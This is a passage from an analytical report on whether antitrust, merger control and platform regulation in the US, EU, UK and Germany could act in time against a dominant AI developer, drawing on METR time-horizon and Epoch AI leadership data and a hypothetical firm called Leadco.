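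This suit comes closest to challenging the company with the leading AI product, but the plaintiffs objected to a distribution contract, not to ChatGPT's quality or the size of OpenAI's lead. If the court accepted their market definition but found the contract harmless, OpenAI could keep its 80% share.

The other suit is a class action that a group of ChatGPT subscribers brought against Microsoft in a federal court in San Francisco in October 2025. They alleged that Microsoft had used its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing power to limit that supply, keeping ChatGPT's prices high and its quality low while Microsoft built competing products. As evidence, they pointed out that prices fell in mid-2025, when OpenAI started buying computing power from Google.

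Prices for AI models were falling across the industry at the time, so the coincidence proves little by itself. The subscribers may also have trouble claiming damages, because federal law generally allows only direct buyers to recover them and the subscribers bought from OpenAI, not Microsoft. A win would compensate them for past overcharges but would do much less to change the future market, since Microsoft had already loosened its control.

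### Chips and Hugging Face

The FTC has been looking into Arm, a British company that licenses its chip designs to most makers of phone processors and a growing number of data-centre chip makers. Qualcomm, one of Arm's largest customers, complained to American, European and Korean authorities in 2025 that Arm was restricting access to its technology as it prepared to sell its own chips. Arm rejected the accusation. If the FTC pursued that theory, it would face the same difficulty as a customer cut off by Leadco, because American courts rarely punish a supplier for refusing to deal with a company that has become its rival.

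Merger law gives the Justice Department an easier starting point in its inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train AI models, and Hugging Face runs the main public site where they share models and data. Because the companies sell different things, the merger would barely change the concentration index in either market. The department would have to show that Nvidia could use the site against its competitors and would have reason to. For instance, Nvidia could make the site's widely used software run better on its own chips, or learn from the site which models other chipmakers' customers were adopting.

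In December 2021, the FTC sued to stop a similar deal, Nvidia's purchase of Arm. It argued that Nvidia would gain control of technology its rivals depended on. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later, about 17 months after announcing it. The length of the review mattered less than it would have in a monopolization case, because Nvidia could not take over Arm during the review.

A successful challenge to the Hugging Face deal would stop Nvidia from acquiring a useful site, but it would not reduce the advantage of Nvidia's chips over its competitors'. It also would not affect any frontier developer's lead, since none is a buyer in the deal.

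### The FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In autumn 2026 it emerged that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The investigation concerns consumer protection, not antitrust, though the FTC enforces both kinds of law.

Section 5 of the FTC Act covers both competition and consumer protection, banning unfair methods of competition and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company misled reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the benefits. In neither case does the FTC have to define a market or show that the firm is dominant.

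That could make consumer protection useful where antitrust law does not apply. The FTC could act against a developer with a 5% market share, or against one that had overstated the safety of its models. An order might require better security or more honest claims, and it could bind the company for many years. But it would have to address the injury or the deception. A developer that described its models accurately and protected its customers could comply in full while extending its capability lead.

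### What the actions have in common

Apart from the FTC's consumer protection inquiry, these actions concern access to users, the supply of computing power and chips, or a deal between companies. None of the actions treats a lead in AI capability as the problem. The European Commission's other AI investigation, which Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight* dates to 9 December 2025, concerns Google's use of publishers' and YouTube creators' material for its AI products. The Commission's July 2026 order that Google give rival assistants equal access to Android features also concerns access to users. It was issued under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on large platforms in advance.

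One reason is that the law requires a market and some objectionable conduct. Another is that authorities get most of their evidence from businesses that want something another company controls. Half of the complainants in the WhatsApp case, for example, were American AI companies. A rival developer whose only problem was worse models would have nothing to ask for. The leading developers have also appeared more often as victims than as suspects. OpenAI stood to benefit from the WhatsApp order, while British and American officials worried about the influence Microsoft might have over it.

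The WhatsApp case shows how fast an authority can act in favourable conditions. The Commission took 187 days from opening its investigation to issuing the order, while a full investigation takes almost four years on average, according to a study that Kirkwood cites. An order issued in 187 days would fall within Leadco's 18-month lead. But only a few authorities have issued such orders in AI markets, all over the same change of terms, so the orders amount to a single test of the tool.

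The conditions were also unusually favorable for the Commission. WhatsApp's position was well established, so the Commission did not have to prove dominance in a young AI market. Several companies complained at once, and Meta had announced the ban publicly three months before it took full effect. Most importantly, Meta could comply by restoring its old terms, so the Commission could give it five working days to do so. Google, by contrast, has until August 2027, more than a year after its order, to make most of the changes to Android because it must build new ways for other assistants to work with the phone.

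If Leadco cut off a group of app makers that relied on its weaker model, the Commission could probably move about as quickly as it did against Meta, provided it could show that Leadco was dominant. For the model Leadco keeps to itself, there would be no earlier terms to restore. The Commission would have to decide who should get access, at what price and with what security precautions, before it finished investigating whether Leadco had done anything wrong.

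## Which laws can act before, or without, proof of wrongdoing

The Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp within eight months, but it first had to find provisionally that Meta had broken the law. Other laws require no such finding. Merger control lets an authority stop a purchase because of its likely effects. British and German officials can change a market in which nobody has broken a rule, and the EU imposes duties on the largest online platforms in advance. Each of these powers still applies only under certain conditions, such as a purchase, a service with tens of millions of users or a market that has worked badly for years. Leadco has bought no other company and keeps its best model to itself, so most of these powers would not reach it.

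### Mergers and the small-target gap

Companies must report large mergers and wait before completing them, so authorities usually learn of a merger before it happens. In the United States, the duty to report depends mainly on the deal's value, with a threshold of about $134 million in 2026, and the first waiting period is normally 30 days. The agencies can also sue over smaller deals or ones that closed years ago.

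The antitrust agencies have had trouble getting more information from companies at the start of a merger review. A court struck down the longer notification form they introduced in 2025. According to The National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026), the FTC's appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026 while the agencies reconsider the form and the reporting thresholds.

The EU test depends on sales. As a rule, the Commission reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. A start-up with excellent technology and few customers can therefore be bought for billions without Commission review. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy for $12.93 billion although its annual revenue is only about $150 million.

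Another Nvidia purchase tested a way around this gap. In April 2024, Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up with negligible revenue that made software for sharing out AI work among chips. The price was about $700 million, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia-Run:ai deal to be reviewed under EU’s merger rules* (2024). EU Reporter explains that Italian law lets the competition authority "call in" a deal below the usual thresholds if it finds a concrete risk to competition. The authority called in the Run:ai deal, then asked the Commission to take over the review under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation.

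The Commission accepted the case on 31 October. Nvidia filed the deal two weeks later (Hirst, 2024, *Nvidia files Run.ai deal to EU merger regulator*). The Commission approved it in December without finding competition concerns. The review took five weeks, but the whole process took about eight months from the announcement.

Nvidia sued anyway. In September 2024 the Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about the DNA-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission could not review a deal at the request of a country whose own authority had no power to review it. Italy's authority did have that power, but Nvidia argues that the power was too loosely defined for companies to rely on and that Italy made its request too late (*Case T-15/25*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

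The first argument has some force. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral* points out that companies cannot know "quickly and easily" whether an authority will call in a small deal. But Nvidia never challenged the Italian decision in Italy, and the EU judges asked it why at a hearing (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*, March 2026). The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

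The ruling will matter more for future acquisitions of small companies than for Run:ai, which Nvidia has owned for two years. MLex counts nine EU countries with call-in powers and another 12 due to get them. If Nvidia wins, those countries could still review small deals under their own laws, but they might no longer be able to refer them to the Commission. A buyer might then face several national reviews at once or no review at all.

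Cunha Rodrigues (2025), who heads Portugal's competition authority, notes in *Crafting the Regulatory Ecosystem for AI* that Portuguese law also has thresholds based on market share. These would catch some deals that a sales test misses, because a start-up can lead a new market with tiny sales. They would not catch the purchase of a laboratory that had sold nothing.

Buyers can also get most of what they want from a start-up without buying it. Microsoft did this with Inflection, and Google did it with the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 and the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025. In the Windsurf deal, Google paid about $2.4 billion, took a non-exclusive licence to the technology, and hired the chief executive and some of his engineers. Three days later, Cognition, another AI start-up, announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf.

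American merger law covers the purchase of "any part of the assets" of a business, so a court could treat a licence combined with a transfer of key staff as an acquisition. It is harder for regulators to notice the deal in time, because companies generally do not have to report non-exclusive licences or new employees. Germany's competition authority concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, but it could not review the deal because Inflection had too little business in Germany.

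The Commission can now more easily block the deals it does review. In 2023 it stopped Booking, which had 60–70% of online hotel agency sales, from buying eTraveli, which mainly sold flights, although the two companies barely competed. Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli* reports that the General Court upheld the decision in September 2026 and held that the Commission need not show that competition would get measurably worse. It can be enough that a deal would "consolidate and perpetuate" weak competition in a market with a dominant company far ahead of its rivals.

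Booking could not buy eTraveli during the appeal, which took almost three years. A leading AI developer that tried to buy a company in a neighbouring market could be blocked in the same way. If it built its own product for that market instead, it would have no merger to report.

### The FTC's broad power

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits somewhat more conduct than the Sherman Act. It has no size threshold, so it already covers every American AI developer. Congress wrote it partly to let the FTC stop harmful practices before they grew into monopolies.

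Appeals courts then narrowed the power. In a 1984 case, four makers of a petrol additive had adopted similar pricing practices without any agreement, and the FTC thought these kept prices high. The Second Circuit overturned the FTC's order. The court required evidence that the companies had meant to harm competition, or at least that they had no legitimate business reason for what they did.

In 2022 the FTC issued a policy statement that read section 5 of the FTC Act much more broadly. It claimed the FTC could act against unfair conduct that tends to harm competition without defining a market or proving actual harm. Courts have not settled whether it can. The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, and in 2024 a judge allowed a claim about an Amazon pricing algorithm, based only on section 5, to go ahead. The trial has not begun.

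General rules might work better for the agency because they would bind a whole industry at once, but in 2024 a federal judge in Texas held that the FTC had no authority to make binding rules about competition. The ruling struck down the agency's ban on most non-compete clauses in employment contracts, and the agency dropped its appeal the following year. It can still bring individual cases under section 5, and a weak version of the test for exclusion would help it challenge Leadco's chip contracts. But it would have to show that Leadco had done something unfair, and building a better model has not counted as unfair on any reading so far.

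### Changing a market without blaming anyone

The UK has used a true no-fault power for years. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can open a market investigation if it reasonably suspects that some feature of a market harms competition. The feature can be the market's structure or the way companies or customers behave. An independent group normally has 18 months, or 24 at most, to decide whether the feature harms competition and what to do about it. The group can order a company to sell part of its business without finding that the company broke the law, so the group imposes no fines.

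The best-known example is the case of BAA, which owned seven British airports, including Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted around London, and Edinburgh and Glasgow in Scotland. The Competition Commission, a predecessor of the CMA, began investigating in March 2007. Two years later it ordered BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Edinburgh or Glasgow, because airports with the same owner had no reason to compete for airlines.

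BAA put Gatwick up for sale before the final report and sold it in 2009. It fought the other required sales in court, at first over a panel member's links to a possible buyer. It sold Edinburgh in 2012 and Stansted in early 2013, almost six years after the investigation began. The CMA reviewed the case in 2016 and found that the sold airports had attracted more passengers and improved their service. The CMA estimated the benefits itself, and air traffic was growing anyway, but few monopolization cases have produced even this much evidence of success.

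An airport is also easier to separate than an AI laboratory. Gatwick had its own runway, staff and customers, so a new owner could take over a working business. If an authority split Leadco, it could give each half a copy of the model, but the researchers and chips that produced the lead would have to be divided between them. A British order to divide an American company would also depend heavily on whether the US government tolerated it.

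The CMA has used the power on cloud computing, an industry that matters to AI. Its investigation ran from October 2023 to July 2025 and found that competition was not working well. The main result was a recommendation that the CMA's board consider investigating Amazon and Microsoft under a separate law on digital markets.

Section 32f of Germany's competition act has given the Federal Cartel Office a similar power since 2023. After an inquiry into an industry, the office can impose remedies if it finds a significant and continuing disturbance of competition. As a last resort, it can break up a dominant company. The disturbance must have lasted, or kept recurring, for three years, with no sign that it will probably end within the next two. If one company took control of a market for AI models within a year, that control would have to last two more years before the office could act. The three-year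 requirement protects companies whose success might be temporary, but it also rules out early action against a lead.

### Duties for the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, app stores, messaging apps, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU sales or a market value of at least €75 billion, and one of these services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The service must normally have reached those user numbers three years in a row.

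A gatekeeper must, for example, let users take their data elsewhere, and may not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover (Maruccia, *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*). The Commission does not have to define a market in the antitrust sense or show that anyone was harmed.

The first six gatekeepers, named in September 2023, were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The law therefore already binds some frontier developers, but only for their older services. Google has duties as the owner of Android and its search engine, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are not gatekeepers and have none. Gatekeepers must also tell the Commission about any planned purchase of a digital company, however small, which partly closes the gap in merger control.

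AI models are not on the DMA's list. The European Commission published its first review of the DMA on 28 April 2026 and called the law "fit for purpose", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* explains that the review left the list unchanged and did not add generative AI for now. The Commission has to review the law only every three years.

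A popular chatbot might qualify anyway, as a search engine or a virtual assistant. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well over the threshold. That feature launched in late 2024, so if the Commission counted it separately, the three-year presumption would probably not apply before 2028.

The Commission can act even when the presumption does not apply. In November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, neither of which met the numerical thresholds. In its preliminary findings the following June, it proposed to name both as gatekeepers because customers depended on them and found it hard to leave. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission also called the companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" when businesses choose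 a cloud provider.

At the end of November 2026, the final decision was still weeks away, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. The companies would then have six months to comply. Even if the Commission decided before the end of the year, the duties would not apply until about 19 months after the investigations began, which is longer than Leadco's lead.

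The DMA also lets the Commission designate a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will soon, and apply a shorter list of duties meant to keep the market open. A company whose chatbot is rapidly gaining users and business customers could fit this description. But the duties concern access to the service and the data around it, and none would require a developer to share its model. The closest they come is a rule that gatekeeper search engines must sell rivals data about queries and clicks on fair terms.

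The UK's version, in force since January 2025, is more flexible. The CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. The company must also have worldwide turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion. The CMA then writes duties for that company alone. It designated Google in general search in October 2025, after nine months. The designation covers the AI summaries in Google's results but not its Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review.

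To judge whether a firm's power is entrenched, the CMA has to look at least five years ahead. Officials making that forecast for an AI developer would be as uncertain as everyone else, but they would at least be considering the right question, which is whether its lead will last. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown so fast that the turnover test may not exempt them for long.

German law has a similar rule for large platforms, section 19a. The Federal Cartel Office can designate a company as having "paramount significance for competition across markets" and then forbid particular practices, such as favouring its own products. The Office considers the company's finances, data and position in several markets together, so it does not have to prove dominance in each. Leadco's spread into twenty markets could count against it. But the rule covers only companies with substantial business on platforms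 or networks that connect different groups of users. A developer that only sold access to a model might fall outside it, while one whose chatbot carried advertisements or other companies' apps probably would not.

| Law | Trigger | What the authority can do | Time taken | Frontier developers today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger control | An acquisition | Sue to block or undo it | Normally 30 days for a first review; Nvidia gave up buying Arm after 17 months | Only when they buy something |
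| EU merger control | An acquisition above the sales thresholds, or a national referral | Block it or set conditions | Run:ai: eight months from announcement to approval | Only when they buy something |
| FTC Act, section 5 | An unfair method of competition | Order the company to stop | Amazon: over three years without a trial | All, for their conduct |
| UK market investigation | A feature of a market that harms competition | Impose remedies, including a forced sale | BAA: two years to the order, almost six to the last sale | Possible, if they sell in the UK |
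| German section 32f | A disturbance of competition lasting three years | Impose remedies, with a breakup as a last resort | Up to about three years for the inquiry and the order | Unlikely so far |
| EU Digital Markets Act | A listed service that is an important gateway | Enforce fixed duties with fines | Cloud: at least 19 months from investigation to duties | Google, Meta and Microsoft, for other services |
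| UK strategic market status | Entrenched power in a digital activity, plus high turnover | Write duties for one company | Google search: nine months to designation | Google, for search and mobile platforms |
| German section 19a | Paramount significance across markets | Forbid listed practices | Seven months (Google) to 21 months (Apple) to designation | Google, Meta and Microsoft |

### Proposals that never became law

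American lawmakers considered a general no-fault power several times between 1968 and 1979. A task force led by Phil Neal, dean of the University of Chicago Law School, proposed a Concentrated Industries Act to President Lyndon Johnson in 1968. It would have applied to large industries in which four or fewer companies had held at least 70% of sales for most of a decade. Courts would have reduced each leading company's share to 12% or less. Robert Bork, a member of the task force, dissented.

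Donald Turner, who had recently run the Antitrust Division, argued in 1969 that the courts might not need a new law, because they could treat long-lasting monopoly power as illegal whatever its origin, unless it rested on something like economies of scale or continuing superior performance. The economist Oliver Williamson gave a reason for this in 1972. A company may become dominant through luck or its rivals' early mistakes, and the market may not correct the result for a very long time. He would have allowed the government to break up such a company once its industry had matured.

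Williamson's argument applies quite well to AI, where one good research bet might put a developer far ahead. But he did not want the government to intervene while an industry was still developing, and a decisive capability lead could arise at that stage.

Senator Philip Hart of Michigan introduced the most ambitious proposal, the Industrial Reorganization Act, in 1972. It presumed monopoly power if a company's annual after-tax return on net worth exceeded 15% for five years, if competitors had barely competed on price for three years, or if four or fewer companies made half of an industry's sales in a single year. A new commission would have drawn up plans to reorganize seven industries, including cars, steel, energy and computers, for a special court to approve. Companies could have defended themselves by showing that their power came from valid patents or that a breakup would eliminate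 substantial economies of scale.

Leadco would meet Hart's third test by itself, since it receives half of all spending on model access. It could probably meet the first test too if the weaker model made money. But it would have a good defence, because it would be hard to show that two smaller laboratories would train models as efficiently as one large one.

Hart's bill never came to a vote in the full Senate. A commission that President Jimmy Carter set up to review the antitrust laws considered no-fault cases in its 1979 report, but left the idea for further study instead of recommending a law.

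The proposals lost support for several reasons. They relied on evidence that concentrated industries earned high profits because companies there avoided competing. In 1973 the economist Harold Demsetz argued instead that the largest companies earned more because they were more efficient, and many economists came to agree. Japanese cars and foreign steel made it harder to argue that the big American producers faced no competition. The long *IBM* trial gave people little confidence that courts could reorganize a whole industry. The administration that took office in 1981 had no interest in the idea.

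In June 2020 the European Commission consulted on a "New Competition Tool" that would have let it impose remedies after a market investigation, without finding an infringement or fining anyone. It wanted to use the tool on markets that were about to tip towards one company as well as those with long-standing problems. One version would have applied even where no company was dominant. Businesses objected that the Commission would in effect be writing laws for particular companies, and some lawyers doubted that the EU treaties allowed the tool. In December the Commission instead proposed the DMA, which has a fixed list of services and duties. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended a revised tool in his 2024 report on the EU economy.

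The tool would have suited Leadco's case better than any law now in force in Europe, because officials could have acted while a market was tipping. But they would still have needed a market to investigate, and a model that Leadco used only internally might not have been part of one.

### Rules now or later

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), makes the fullest case for acting in advance on AI. It describes the industry as a stack of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argues that a few companies control the lower layers. At the time, estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chip market ranged from 80% to 95%, and three companies led cloud computing.

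Some argue that antitrust comes too late because the government has to wait for harmful conduct and then sue one company at a time. Private lawsuits may not make up for this, since a developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider has good reason not to sue it. Judges also know less about the technology than a specialist agency would, and their precedents are harder to change than an agency's rules.

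Narechania and Sitaraman would instead borrow rules from railways, telephone networks and other utilities. A cloud provider might have to serve every AI developer on equal terms, for instance, or make it easy to switch to a competitor. Some companies might have to choose between running a cloud service and building applications on it. The government could also offer its own computing power. Narechania and Sitaraman cite as precedent rules that made internet carriers treat all online services alike, and credit those rules with helping the services grow.

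The usual objection to rules that apply before wrongdoing is proved is that AI changes too quickly for them. Supporters answer that the products change quickly but the industry's structure does not, so the likely harms are already visible. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which officials know too little to regulate a new technology well, and by the time they know enough, the companies are powerful enough to resist.

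Critics cite the DMA as a warning. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research organization generally sceptical of new platform regulation, argues that the law risks ageing quickly because it was written for the internet before AI, whereas ordinary antitrust has open-ended standards that can adapt to new technology. Zheng (2025), in *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, thinks the DMA's rules are broad enough to deal with data and computing power, but she also warns that they may not fit AI services. A social network becomes more useful to everyone on it when another person joins, while a new ChatGPT subscriber does little for the others. Rules written for social networks may therefore be pointless or harmful when applied to services like ChatGPT.

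A rule can also preserve an arrangement that would otherwise have changed. If a 2019 law had banned cloud companies from investing in AI developers, Microsoft could not have financed OpenAI, and Google, which had its own chips and data centres, might have faced less competition. Narechania and Sitaraman partly accept this point. They would not yet separate chip design from cloud computing, because combining the two may have benefits. They would start with milder rules on equal treatment and switching.

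They are more convincing about chips and cloud computing than about models. The same three cloud companies still lead the market, with shares that CNA puts at 28%, 21% and 14% in the first quarter of 2026. Rules that guaranteed other developers access to computing power would help rivals stay close to the leader, and would do limited damage if the industry changed. Their case for regulating models in advance is weaker, because the ranking of the leading developers has been much less stable. Requiring cloud providers to treat developers equally would also do little against a developer like Leadco, which reserves its own chips and owes its lead to research.

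But waiting for the order to settle has a drawback, because new laws are slow too. The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, and the first gatekeepers had to comply in March 2024, 39 months later. At the same pace, frontier developers would have to comply with a law proposed in January 2027 by April 2030.

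## What measurements show about the speed of AI and the length of leads

How much the length of a four-year case or a 39-month lawmaking process matters depends on how far AI advances in that time and how long one developer stays ahead. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, and Epoch AI, which ranks models against each other. METR's figures make courts look far too slow, but Epoch AI's rankings make court action look less necessary, because no model since early 2024 has held the top place for as long as 100 days.

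### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it. METR pays specialists to do over a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to get the chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

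METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unsupervised. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

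METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates depend mostly on the starting year. Poleg, a writer who charts METR's results, gives a doubling time of 188 days (about six months) for the whole period and 129 days (just over four months) since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, gives about three and a half months for recent models. At that rate, task length grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate. The faster estimates are less certain because they rest on fewer models.

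By spring 2026 METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced results from a new round of METR tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

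METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement than on coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

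Doublings of the time horizon also differ in how much progress they represent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

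Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. He draws on data from inside OpenAI and Google, and says the gap arises because tasks a computer can grade are tidier than ordinary jobs. He adds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's own time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

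METR accepts much of this. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee with no background knowledge could do in that time, and found that models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Naam's evidence shows more about how capable models are at work today than about how fast they are improving, since four months is a short time to establish a trend.

### What the doublings imply for a court case

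The table shows how much the time horizon would grow during several periods if either of two doubling times held.

| Period | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months, about the time it took to get an interim order against Meta | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 18 months, the length of Leadco's lead | 6 times | 23 times |
| 23 months, from the Microsoft suit to the liability ruling | 10 times | 54 times |
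| Four years, a fairly quick monopolization case | 116 times | 4,096 times |

Over a four-year case, the length of the tasks a model can do would double 12 times at the faster rate and just under seven times at the slower one. A model that could do a 16-hour task when the government sued could, by the end of the case, do a task that would take a person about 11 months of full-time work at the slower rate, or more than 30 years at the faster one. Nobody has a set of tasks that long, so nobody could test this.

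The two estimates differ by a factor of 35 after four years and by less than two after eight months. A quick procedure therefore also lets officials make a reasonable guess about the technology their order will apply to, which a judge in a four-year case can't do. Google's objection to search remedies that cover generative AI shows the difficulty.

### Why fast progress is not the same as power

None of these numbers measures market power. Suppose Leadco's horizon is 16 hours, its rival's is eight, and both double every four months. After four years both horizons are 4,096 times as long, but the rival is still four months behind and customers still have the same two suppliers. Leadco has gained no ability to raise prices or shut its rival out. If the rival stopped improving, Leadco would gain a great deal of that ability, but a graph of Leadco's progress would look the same.

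Sales figures show that frontier models are a much less concentrated market than the advanced packaging that AI chips need. In *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy*, Akimitsu (2026) calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 1,150 for use of frontier models, roughly what nine firms of nearly equal size would produce. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The index for advanced packaging is 8,100, because one company does about 90% of the work. Akimitsu also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because an efficient firm may simply have won customers.

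Time horizons are even less closely linked to political power. A computer can check the answers to METR's original tasks, but it can't check success at winning an election or keeping an army's loyalty in the same way. A horizon 4,000 times as long would not give a company 4,000 times as much influence over a government. But a small general improvement might matter a lot if it came in the right area. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic released Mythos. A company that found such flaws first and kept them secret could gain an advantage over a government, and time horizons would not reveal it.

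### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. GPT-4's first version scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. In July 2026 Epoch AI used the index to calculate how long each leading model had stayed ahead. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Another 16 models had taken the top place by June 2026, and the median time there was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days.

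At that pace, the top place would change hands about 29 times during a four-year case. Even GPT-4's lead was shorter than the time any of the monopolization cases described earlier took to reach a finding of liability. Leadco's 18-month lead would be 50 percent longer than the longest on record.

But the median tracks individual models, not the companies that antitrust law is concerned with. OpenAI's new models often overtook its own earlier ones. For example, o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and o1 replaced it in December, so OpenAI led for 194 days without a break. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI also led from June to November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it, and again from 11 December until at least the end of June 2026. In total, it led for about 85% of the time from September 2024 to June 2026, or slightly more.

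On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's lead looks much more like a lasting one, though it is thin. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.0 against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap far smaller than the margin of error. Epoch AI counts any higher top score as a new lead and warns that some of these leads are within that margin. It also recalculates old scores as it adds new benchmarks. In the table that accompanied an earlier analysis, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored high enough to have led for two weeks in early 2026, but in the July table it never led. OpenAI's competitors were close enough throughout that a customer who disliked its prices could have switched without losing much.

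Companies that give their models away have been a little further behind. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which limits what a leader can charge for older capabilities. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average. It counted an open-weight model as caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. The lag was six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

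Open-weight models are probably further behind than public benchmarks suggest, because developers can tune a model to do well on those benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

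Gaps between countries are similar. Every model that has led the index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. On almost all of these measures, followers have caught up in under a year, and often in a few months.

### Two readings of the same speed

The speed of AI progress could mean that courts are too slow to matter. By the time a judge ruled on a developer's conduct, the models in the case would be several generations old, and a remedy written for them might not cover the products customers had moved on to. The same speed could also make courts less necessary, because so far the leader's product has become outdated within weeks or months.

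The second reading fits the evidence since 2023 better, at least for models on public sale. No developer has had a lead long enough to justify even a fast case against the lead itself, and a court that had broken up OpenAI in 2023 over GPT-4 would have been acting against a lead that was about to disappear. But if a leader started to improve faster than everyone else, the first reading would become the important one, because the law would be slow and nothing else would be eroding the lead. Public rankings would be a poor way to notice that a leader was pulling away.

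### What the rankings miss

Epoch AI's index can score only models with enough public results, and Epoch notes that leading laboratories do not always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its July table lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without a score. The index therefore shows OpenAI in front from April 2026 without accounting for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering to selected partners. METR also warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

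METR published the fullest outside look at unreleased models, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

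Outsiders cannot see part of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

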